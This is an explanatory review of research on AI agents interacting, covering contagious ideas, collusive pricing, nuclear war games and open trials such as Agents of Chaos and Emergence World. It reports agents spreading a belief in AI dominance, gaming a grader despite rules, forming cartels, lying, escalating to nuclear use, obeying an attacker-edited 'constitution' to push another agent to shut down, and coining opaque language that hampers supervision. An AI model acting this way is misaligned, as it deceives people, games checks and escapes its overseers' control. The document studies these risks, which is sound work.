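Objections failed to spread in Shen and colleagues' organisations. The opposite danger is that bad behaviour spreads. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. Anderson cites it when he says that such spread is easy to mitigate for now. Its authors include researchers at Anthropic, but it covers models from several developers.

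Researchers put six agents to work on a coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread through direct messages. Some ideas were harmless, such as a deep love of whales, and others were harmful, such as a belief that AI should dominate people. To find wording that would spread, the researchers had another language model rewrite the instructions over many generations and kept the versions that worked best. They counted an agent as converted only if the memory file it left for its future self clearly promoted the idea.

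The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. Gemini agents that adopted the belief often wrote programs to preserve it, and many groups discussed isolating or removing agents that had not adopted it. They seldom went beyond discussion, though in one of 20 runs an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it.

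To test whether ideas could spread through a large network, the researchers also passed them along chains of up to ten meetings. After each meeting, an agent kept only what it had written to a file. An idea spreads through the network if each carrier converts more than one other agent on average. If one meeting in five leads to a conversion, for example, each carrier has to meet more than five new agents.

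Many ideas survived the chain but changed along the way. A message about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. The versions that kept their meaning often told each agent to copy the text word for word. A short warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

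Warning agents against cheating helps less when the cheat looks like a useful technique, as it did in a Google DeepMind experiment described in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The researchers had 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 mathematics problems, and told them that proofs had to be genuine and that cheating would earn no credit. After the group had properly solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader, and the group used it to "solve" the other 34 in the next 27 minutes.

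The cheat spread through a library meant to help the agents learn from one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for good methods found fraudulent ones and learned how they worked. Nine agents used the trick despite the rules. Five more refused at first but later gave in, partly because cheating agents kept solving problems before honest ones could finish. One of the five decided that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff".

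Another 24 agents refused to cheat and tried to stop it by warning the others, filing bug reports or boycotting the work. They failed because nobody was watching the channel for complaints and they had no way to remove a false proof. The other 62 agents never noticed the cheating. Most of the 38 agents that took a side opposed it, yet every remaining problem ended up with a fraudulent solution. As with the ignored emails in Shen and colleagues' organisations, an honest majority is little help if its members can't act on what they know. This was a single run on one platform, so the proportions could be quite different in another experiment.

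In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary competition can make a model less cooperative when there is no bad idea to spread, which neither earlier study measured. The researchers, at IBM, ran more than 3,500 games with four models from other developers. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma or something similar, in which three players talked and then chose whether to cooperate, over five rounds. The researchers asked the models yes-or-no questions about their attitudes before and after, and scored each trait from 0 to 1.

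Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to become less cooperative and more willing to manipulate, especially when another player had instructions to win by any means. Results for Qwen2.5-72B were mixed, and gpt-oss-120b changed little or became more cooperative. Contagion is therefore not a general property of language models. The questions measured how the models described themselves, which may not match how they would act.

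Chang and colleagues found that repeating a model's original instructions before every turn, an obvious remedy, often backfired. Llama's agreeableness fell by 0.17 after games among players with identical instructions and by 0.32 after games that included a malicious player. With the instructions repeated, agreeableness fell by 0.46. When the researchers also reminded the model of kind or cooperative statements it had agreed with before the game, agreeableness fell by only 0.06. One possible reason is that the original instructions called the model "a competitive game player", so repeating them emphasized competition. The brief warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues used was much more specific, so its success doesn't mean that other reminders will keep agents well behaved.

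### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Several of these results suggest that better models will remove much of these problems. Mythos 5 made peace in nearly every run, pooled information far better than the other models and coped with a lying source. Opus 4.5 closed most of the ethics gap in two kinds of task where Opus 4.1 had failed. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning agents individually, which is more pessimistic than its truce figures alone would suggest.

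The company is cautious because skill at a task and willingness to cooperate can develop separately. A more capable agent can take forceful action faster, and Mythos agents often locked out the others before making peace. If such an agent makes peace 98% of the time, its fights in the remaining 2% of cases may do more damage than fights between weaker agents that can't complete their attacks. The experiment did not measure damage, so it can't show which effect is larger.

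Newer models also differ from older ones in more than capability. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, resisted the belief in AI dominance when Gemini 3 Flash did not, which suggests that a developer's training matters too. Training goals can also conflict. Anderson wants agents to stay on task when a group tries to recruit them, but an agent that sticks to its task too firmly may behave like those that fought over the programming language. He also points to research on biases that pass between agents through subtle associations, which would be harder to filter out than openly stated ideas.

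Even if the newest models behave well with copies of themselves, they will share markets and networks with older and cheaper models. A truce in Anthropic's experiment needed all three agents to agree, and because they were copies of the same model, they were likely to judge similar settlements fair. Running the same task with one Mythos 5 agent and two Opus 4.6 agents, or with models from three developers, would show whether one cooperative agent can lead the others to a truce or is the first to be locked out.

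## Simulated markets and simulated wars

The laboratory experiments mostly put copies of one model together for a few hours. Simulations can run a market for hundreds of rounds, or a crisis until one side wins, so each agent has time to react to the others. They can therefore test the theory's predictions that sellers can keep prices high without an agreement and that rivals can drive each other into a fight by trying to look resolute.

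### Programs that learn to overcharge

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, such as after a particular pair of prices in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the best score and occasionally tries another. After each round, it adjusts the score of the price it chose, using the profit it earned and the best score available in the situation that followed.

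Suppose a price has a score of 100, earns 30 this round and leads to a situation in which the best score is 90. If the program values the next round at 90% of this one, its new estimate of the score is 30 + 0.9 × 90 = 111. If it moves the old score a tenth of the way towards that estimate, the score rises to 101.1. Over many rounds, the scores come to reflect how the rival reacts, even though the program has no description of the rival.

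The sellers in this market offer similar but not identical products, so a cheaper seller wins more customers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the sellers' joint profit is highest at a price of about 1.92. The table applies the market's demand formula to four pairs of prices.

| Prices | Seller A's profit per round | Seller B's profit per round |
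|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A charges 1.60, B charges 1.92 | 40.5 | 17.3 |
| Both charge 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Both charge about 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

A seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.60 gains 6.8 in the first round. If its rival follows, it then earns 6.5 less than before in every round until prices recover. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that the Q-learning programs behaved as though they had learned this. Given enough time, they responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their prices, and this punishment faded over several rounds.

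Many economists doubted that firms would use such programs, because training them is slow and expensive and competitors can easily exploit the trained program. Firms that use language models avoid this training, because the developers have already done it, and the models can handle a much wider range of situations.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit from the previous 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The copies could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a program. Their instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

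The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The profit instructions repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The undercutting instructions included a reminder that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets, but the profit instructions led to higher prices and to profits close to the maximum. In some runs, the sellers charged even more than a monopolist would.

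An owner could easily write the profit instructions without thinking about overcharging. Asking the model about the risk would not help either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it would not.

Prices also stayed high when demand fluctuated at random and when one seller had a better product. Telling the models to prefer earlier profit to later made almost no difference to prices, which averaged 1.69 with or without the instruction. This is surprising, because in theory impatience makes high prices harder to sustain. The instruction did make the models write about price wars more often, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future.

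A change of emphasis had an even larger effect in a simulated auction. Two models bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bid won. Models reminded of the benefit of paying less made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those reminded of the benefit of bidding more made 0.6%.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so in February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, 43% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. Two sellers that both charged a steady 1.79 would have earned about 32.5 each. The shortfall suggests that prices were often uneven or so high that they reduced the sellers' own profits. Customers in such a market can therefore pay much more while the sellers gain little.

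Some firms already use generative AI to set prices. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu. The experiments do not show that these firms overcharge, because the simulated market is much simpler than a real one and, for instance, no new competitor can enter it.

### Strategy or failed learning

Some economists attribute the high prices to slow or failed learning instead of strategy. Suppose a Q-learning program tries a price of 1.60 only a few times, and its rival happens to charge 1.60 in the same rounds. The program records a profit of 27.2, less than the 33.7 it earns when both charge 1.92, so it stops trying 1.60. It never learns that charging 1.60 would earn 40.5 if its rival stayed at 1.92. Two programs can get stuck at a high price this way even if neither would retaliate against a price cut.

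Fish and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that gives this explanation some support. Telling Q-learning programs that customers buy less when prices rise can substantially change the outcome, which suggests that what the programs fail to learn matters. The explanations also lead to different forecasts. Failed learning should become rarer as programs improve, but better programs may be better at sustaining a deliberate strategy.

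The test described in the section on theory, forcing one program to cut its price, can separate the two explanations. But it is not enough to see the rival lower its price in response, because even a seller that cares only about the coming round would do that. Its best price falls from about 1.66 to about 1.53 when the other seller's price drops from 1.92 to 1.60. Such a seller would not, however, charge 1.92 in the first place, or return to it after the other seller does.

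A program that punishes price cuts will hold the high price until another seller is forced to cut its price, then lower its own and later restore it. The seller that made the cut must also earn less than it would have by leaving its price alone. If it earns more, the programs had failed to find a profitable move, and the threat of retaliation was not what kept the price high.

In one test, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by almost the same amount. The text in a model's notes therefore affects its prices, but only modestly. Price wars also came up rarely, in 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans.

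The researchers also measured how sellers responded to each other during ordinary play. With the profit instructions, a seller charged about 0.10 less when its competitor had charged 1.00 less in the previous round, and part of the reduction carried over into later rounds. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But the punishment is mild. If a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.60 and kept it there, a rival responding this way would eventually charge about 1.86, and the seller that made the cut would then earn about 38 per round, up from 33.7. This calculation uses an average response and could miss a sharper reaction to large cuts.

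Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When a seller with the profit instructions faced one with the undercutting instructions, the undercutting seller charged less and earned more. Its rival lowered its price somewhat, but not enough to remove the advantage. The models seem to have kept prices high partly because they predicted price wars, and not because their rivals reliably punished every cut. A single competitor willing to undercut could do a lot of damage to such an arrangement.

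### Sellers that can communicate

In the first round of Anthropic's pricing game, one of the sellers with a private channel pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would serve which part of the market. By the third round, these sellers had agreed on minimum prices. The same concern about price wars appeared in GPT-4's notes, but here an agent used it to persuade its competitors.

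The version without a private channel is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the sellers' exact price matching as collusion, but sellers of the same goods would also charge the same price if competition had pushed them all down to the wholesale price. Customers' losses depend on how far the matched price was above wholesale, and Anthropic gives no profit figures.

Sellers can also collude without matching prices. Pierucci and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different products, although they could not communicate directly. They also describe work by Affonso (2026), in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI agents that shop for customers. A regulator that looked only for identical prices would miss both behaviours.

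Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated market in which agents compete to make money, gives some evidence about how training affects agents' behaviour. Anderson reports that in this market Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

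The change shows that capable models do not inevitably form cartels when placed in a market, but because it covered both kinds of training, it does not show which one was mainly responsible. Developers have good reason to train agents to resist exploitation, since a purchasing agent that believes every claim a sales agent makes is of little use. But a purchasing agent that has learned to win by any means may cheat the supplier.

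Changes in training could also affect many markets at once, since nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index depend on three families of models. However, most of these simulations used copies of a single model, and real competitors may choose different ones. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion in markets where the sellers run different language models.

### War games between language models

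Researchers have used war games to see whether language models also escalate when the simulated stakes are much higher than in a market, where one seller's price cut can at worst ruin a rival. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented nations. The models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, along with Meta's Llama-2 Chat, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, stresses that these were off-the-shelf models. Most of them escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

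All those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Payne gave each of the 30 available actions a score that the models could not see. The scores ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, meaning an all-out exchange. Tactical weapons, for use on the battlefield, started at 450.

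The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation in the games it played.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. A King's College London summary gives the same percentage for games with threats of nuclear strikes. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, and only 18% of the time after an action at the level of tactical use.

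The models also followed through on threats, but this did not make the crisis any safer. When Claude played itself, each copy judged the other's threats highly credible. One side used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Both sides seem to have concluded that they had to act first or act more forcefully, although believing a threat is supposed to make a rival back down.

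Announcements became less reliable as the stakes rose. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, 70% of the time it went further than it had announced. Opponents did not adjust, although they could see the pattern in the record of earlier turns.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and usually stopped short of using tactical weapons. It won six of its eight games against other models when there was a deadline, and used tactical weapons in every game with one. Its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Even so, a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have thought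 GPT-5.2 was very restrained.

### How the rules affect the results

The strategic nuclear war column overstates how often the models chose all-out war. In Payne's simulation, an action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen actions with scores of 725 and 950. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, focuses on the design and interpretation of this accident rule. Accidents in the simulation could only make an action more severe, but in a real crisis an order might also go astray or a weapon might fail.

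A more important rule moved territory after each turn from the side that had taken the milder action to the side that had taken the more severe one, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. Conceding therefore lost ground, which helps to explain why no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne suggests that training may also have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

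In such a game, there is little room for a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. By contrast, the three agents with contradictory programming orders had a good way out, which was to stop and ask a person, and the newest models usually took it. Payne's games are therefore better evidence of how models fight than of whether they would find a way to avoid a war. But the rules do not fully explain the models' behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although escalation would have gained it territory.

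A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), removed the opponent and the scoring. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and asked them to recommend one of a fixed set of actions. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the threat was worded, and asked every question five times with the options in random order.

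The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, and nearly all of these were threats. A model can look cautious on average and still be the most likely to make the worst choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers.

These rates look much lower than Payne's partly because they are measured per answer instead of per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, nearly half of the games would include at least one. This is still far below 95%, so the opponent, the scoring and the growing history of the crisis probably all made the models more likely to use nuclear weapons. The two studies also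 used different scenarios and mostly different models, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers, with all five answers agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. The researchers cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. With this much variation, Payne's 21 games are enough to show that a behavior is possible, but not to reliably estimate how often it will occur. Payne acknowledges that his sample was too small to be statistically confident about every result.

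### Comparisons with human players

People also escalate in war games, so the models' record means little without a human comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have been slower to use nuclear weapons.

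The Stanford brief mentions a 2021 study that found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The automation was older than today's language models, which suggests that speed or distance from the decision may matter as well as a particular model's judgement. But designers may have automated the games about the most severe crises, in which case the automation would not be the cause.

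Payne compares his models mainly with history. No leader has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, and he suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But the models were playing a game, and human players who gained territory by escalating and knew that nobody would die might also use tactical nuclear weapons freely. Having military officers play the same games under the same rules would show how much of the escalation comes from the models. Pairing each officer with a model as an adviser would be more realistic, because no government is proposing to let a language model command its forces alone.

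Simulations can show how a given model tends to act when researchers know the rules and can change them one at a time. They are much weaker as forecasts of what would happen with real stakes, several governments and human commanders who can overrule the machine. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that AI may contribute most to stability by helping leaders explore how crises could unfold, rather than by making decisions.

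### Autonomous systems in military use

Armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, according to Payne. Jensen and colleagues report, however, that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. The two exceptions are North Korea and Israel.

A promise to keep people in control does not cover the assessments and options those people receive. If two governments in a crisis both used models that classified restraint as weakness, each leader might receive advice to escalate, and each would see the other's escalation as confirmation. Humans would give every order, but the interaction between the two models' advice could still make the crisis worse. Human control would prevent this only if the leaders had the time and information to question the advice.

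The Ukrainian drone swarms that Kempkey and colleagues describe are the clearest case of autonomous systems coordinating in combat. The drones in a swarm belong to one side and share a goal, so the main danger is miscoordination. The war games, by contrast, simulate systems that have opposing goals and react to each other.

There is much less evidence about encounters between different forces' autonomous systems. The SIPRI essay's example of two cyber agents that provoke each other into ever more aggressive attacks is hypothetical, and Kempkey and colleagues also treat failures in such encounters as a possibility to prepare for. Armed forces also have reasons to keep these encounters secret. If one did set off an escalation, outsiders might at first see only that one side had fired on the other.

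## Trials in open settings and a public network of agents

In the simulated markets and war games, agents could choose only from moves that a researcher had listed in advance. In an open trial, agents have working tools such as email and file storage, and they interact with people and one another without a script.

### Six agents on a chat server

For *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues set up six agents in February 2026. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, stored its memory in ordinary text files, and could rewrite its own instructions. The agents used email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

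Seven of the study's eleven main cases are failures that involved one agent at a time. Ash, for example, wiped its own email setup to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had asked it to keep, but the secret remained in the online mailbox. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. These failures are serious, but a test of a single agent could reveal them, so they don't support the claim that interaction adds new risks.

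The clearest case of one agent endangering others began when a researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in special ways. On one, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused to follow the document about half the time, but the researcher reworded each refused instruction until Ash complied. Ash then emailed Flux to try to manipulate it into shutting down.

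When other agents asked Ash about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained the document without being told to. Jarvis was one of the recipients, so a document that an attacker could edit had reached it through an agent it worked with. A test of how Jarvis treats hostile strangers would not cover that route. The researchers describe no action that Jarvis took as a result, and the case therefore shows only how an attack could spread between agents.

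### The exchange that would not end

In another case, two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop.

In one attempt, a researcher told Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash recognized the mistake but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux realized its error and ended the conversation.

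In the next attempt, the researcher told both agents to answer every message with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Every reply therefore called for another, and neither agent had instructions for ending the exchange. The agents began designing rules for coordination between agents together, which nobody had requested. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

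Accounts differ on how long the exchange lasted. The February text of *Agents of Chaos* gives at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens. The web version, which links to the agents' logs, gives about one hour, after which the agents switched off their own scheduled jobs. The difference matters because only in the first account did the owner have to intervene. Even the longer exchange would have used only about 6,700 tokens a day, very little compared with the 27 million that Anthropic's agents used in their search for security flaws. A loop between agents that spend money or send messages to customers could cost far more.

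### Agents that warned each other

Contact between agents also helped them. Shapira asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file on their servers. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later their owner reminded both to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was trying the same approach on both of them, friendly research talk followed by requests about files. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with such requests.

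No researcher had arranged the warning. But the team found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again in a later conversation.

The same two agents, Doug and Mira, also received an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents recognised the trick, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. Their check was weak because they asked the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor in control of that account would also have said yes. The agents ran on the same model and trusted the same account, so their agreement added little.

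Agents can pass on useful skills in the same way. Prompted by a researcher, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out together why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. A rule against agents teaching each other would have blocked the poisoned constitution, but also this lesson and Doug's warning.

The researchers set out to prove that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often. Repeated attempts make a success likely even when each one will probably fail. If twenty researchers each tried five attacks, and each attack had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. The team also acknowledges that it did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

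The agents also ran under unusually loose conditions. They used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging, and the researchers did not follow its security advice against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. The agents were not very independent either. OpenClaw wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention, but the agents rarely used this to pursue a goal by themselves, and people started most of what they did. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when several people and agents share a channel than of what agents do when left alone together.

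### Emergence AI's simulated towns

Two weeks is still a short trial if firms intend to run agents for months. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that most tests of agents resemble exams, with one task and a score within minutes, and so miss changes that build up over weeks. They work for Emergence AI, a New York company that sells agents to businesses. The company has run two rounds of simulations in which ten agents share a town for about two weeks and choose what to do there, with live news and more than 120 tools.

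The first round, which the company released in May 2026, had five towns under identical rules that banned theft, violence, arson and deception. According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no violence, while those running Gemini 3 Flash committed 111 arsons. In the town that mixed models, Claude agents committed theft and intimidation. A developer who had tested the Claude agents only with copies of themselves would have missed this behaviour, which is close to what non-compositional safety would look like in practice. However, it happened in only one town, where the Claude agents' neighbours were also breaking the rules, and the Claude agents might have been copying them or retaliating against them.

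The second round, in September, had eight towns, of which seven used a single model each and one mixed several. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes how agents coined phrases that other agents adopted. One phrase, "ledger remembers who", was a warning that no action would go unpunished, and the agents used it almost 5,000 times. In some towns, the researchers eventually could not understand a large share of the messages.

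| Model used throughout the town | Messages the researchers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Up to nearly 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to nearly 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% at the highest |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Up to 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | Almost always under 5% |

The seventh single-model town, which ran on Grok 4.3, ended on the fourth day. Its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. All the agents in the first round's Grok town had also died within four days, although they used an older version of the model. Two collapses are stronger evidence than one that the model was responsible. For every other model, the September figures come from one town, and its ten agents are not ten separate tests because they talk to each other all day. If the company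 ran the Gemini town again, the agents might settle on much plainer language.

Satya Nitta, Emergence AI's chief executive, told journalists there was clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent than expected. But the phrases his researchers managed to decode look more like ordinary jargon, which people who work together for weeks also develop, usually to save time. In the GPT town, "clean null" meant a confirmed absence of some signal, and in the mixed town, "cold read" meant an independent check to settle a dispute. Testing whether agents used obscure messages more often before they broke a rule would help show whether they were hiding something or saving time.

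Either way, the agents would be harder to supervise. After the DeepMind experiment in which cheating spread through a group of agents, Clark relayed the suggestion that developers give agents a shared communication system, partly because agents otherwise improvise their own channels. If Emergence AI's results hold up, supervisors who can see every message on such a system may still not understand many of them.

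The researchers also staged emergencies, such as phishing attacks and a false report that lawmakers planned to shut the towns down. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that in one scenario agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, says the main result is that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. But the agents were playing townspeople with assigned personalities and life goals, and a model may treat a vote to kill a character as part of a story. The results would be more convincing if agents behaved the same way during routine office work.

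The company also has a commercial interest in the findings. Nitta concluded from the first round that no safeguards built into a model would be enough, and that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system stays within set limits. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* web page advertises "Verified, governed AI agents". The product may well be a sensible response to a real problem, but someone without a commercial interest in the results should repeat the simulations.

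### Trading real goods through agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest of these trials to the valve negotiation, because agents on both sides bargained for people who kept the results. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a $100 budget. Their agents then haggled for a week on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

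Unlike the study of agents on Discord, this trial had a comparison group. Anthropic ran the same market four times and used only one run for the actual exchange. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The company didn't tell employees this until the end. The table shows the estimated advantage of having Opus.

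| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

The median item sold for $12, so a buyer or seller with the weaker model lost roughly a fifth of a typical price. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in two runs, getting $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The price differences mostly moved money from one employee to another. The deals that Haiku users missed are more worrying, since each could have benefited both the buyer and the seller.

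Anthropic also reports that the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as Opus users did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. But 28 people are too few to rule out that many noticed. If 65% of people would prefer the Opus results, a test of this size would detect that preference only about 30% of the time. These employees also saw the results of all four runs before they ranked them. Ordinary customers would see only the deal they got, so they would have even less information for noticing a disadvantage.

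Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales after accounting for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, however, a modest change in wording altered prices considerably. The results may differ because Fish and colleagues' sellers met in the same market for hundreds of rounds, so a small difference in approach had time to build up. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 study in which people's instructions affected how well their agents did.

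The agents made mistakes that nobody had anticipated. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. This was funny among colleagues, but a sales agent that invented a fact about a valve could leave its firm liable for a false statement. The market was friendlier than most. The traders were volunteers, and one asked his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his coworkers. Firms with more at stake would have reasons to deploy agents that mislead the other side or look for weaknesses in its model.

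### Moltbook

In all three trials, the researchers chose which agents would meet. On Moltbook, a public discussion site similar to Reddit but open only to AI agents, agents belonging to strangers can read and answer one another. *Agents of Chaos* reports that 2.6 million agents registered in the site's first weeks, far more than in any of the trials. But registrations are a poor measure of interaction, because one person can register many agents and an agent can register without ever posting.

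Ash was one of the agents that used Moltbook. The day after Ash wiped its email setup, its owner asked it to post a summary of the previous day. Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work" and revealed that the secret existed. A day later, acquaintances outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on its "arrests" list, accusing it of deleting Shapira's password without authorisation. In fact, Shapira had asked for the deletion and confirmed it. The accusing agent belonged to a stranger and had read an incomplete account of what happened. A test of Ash alone would not have included that agent.

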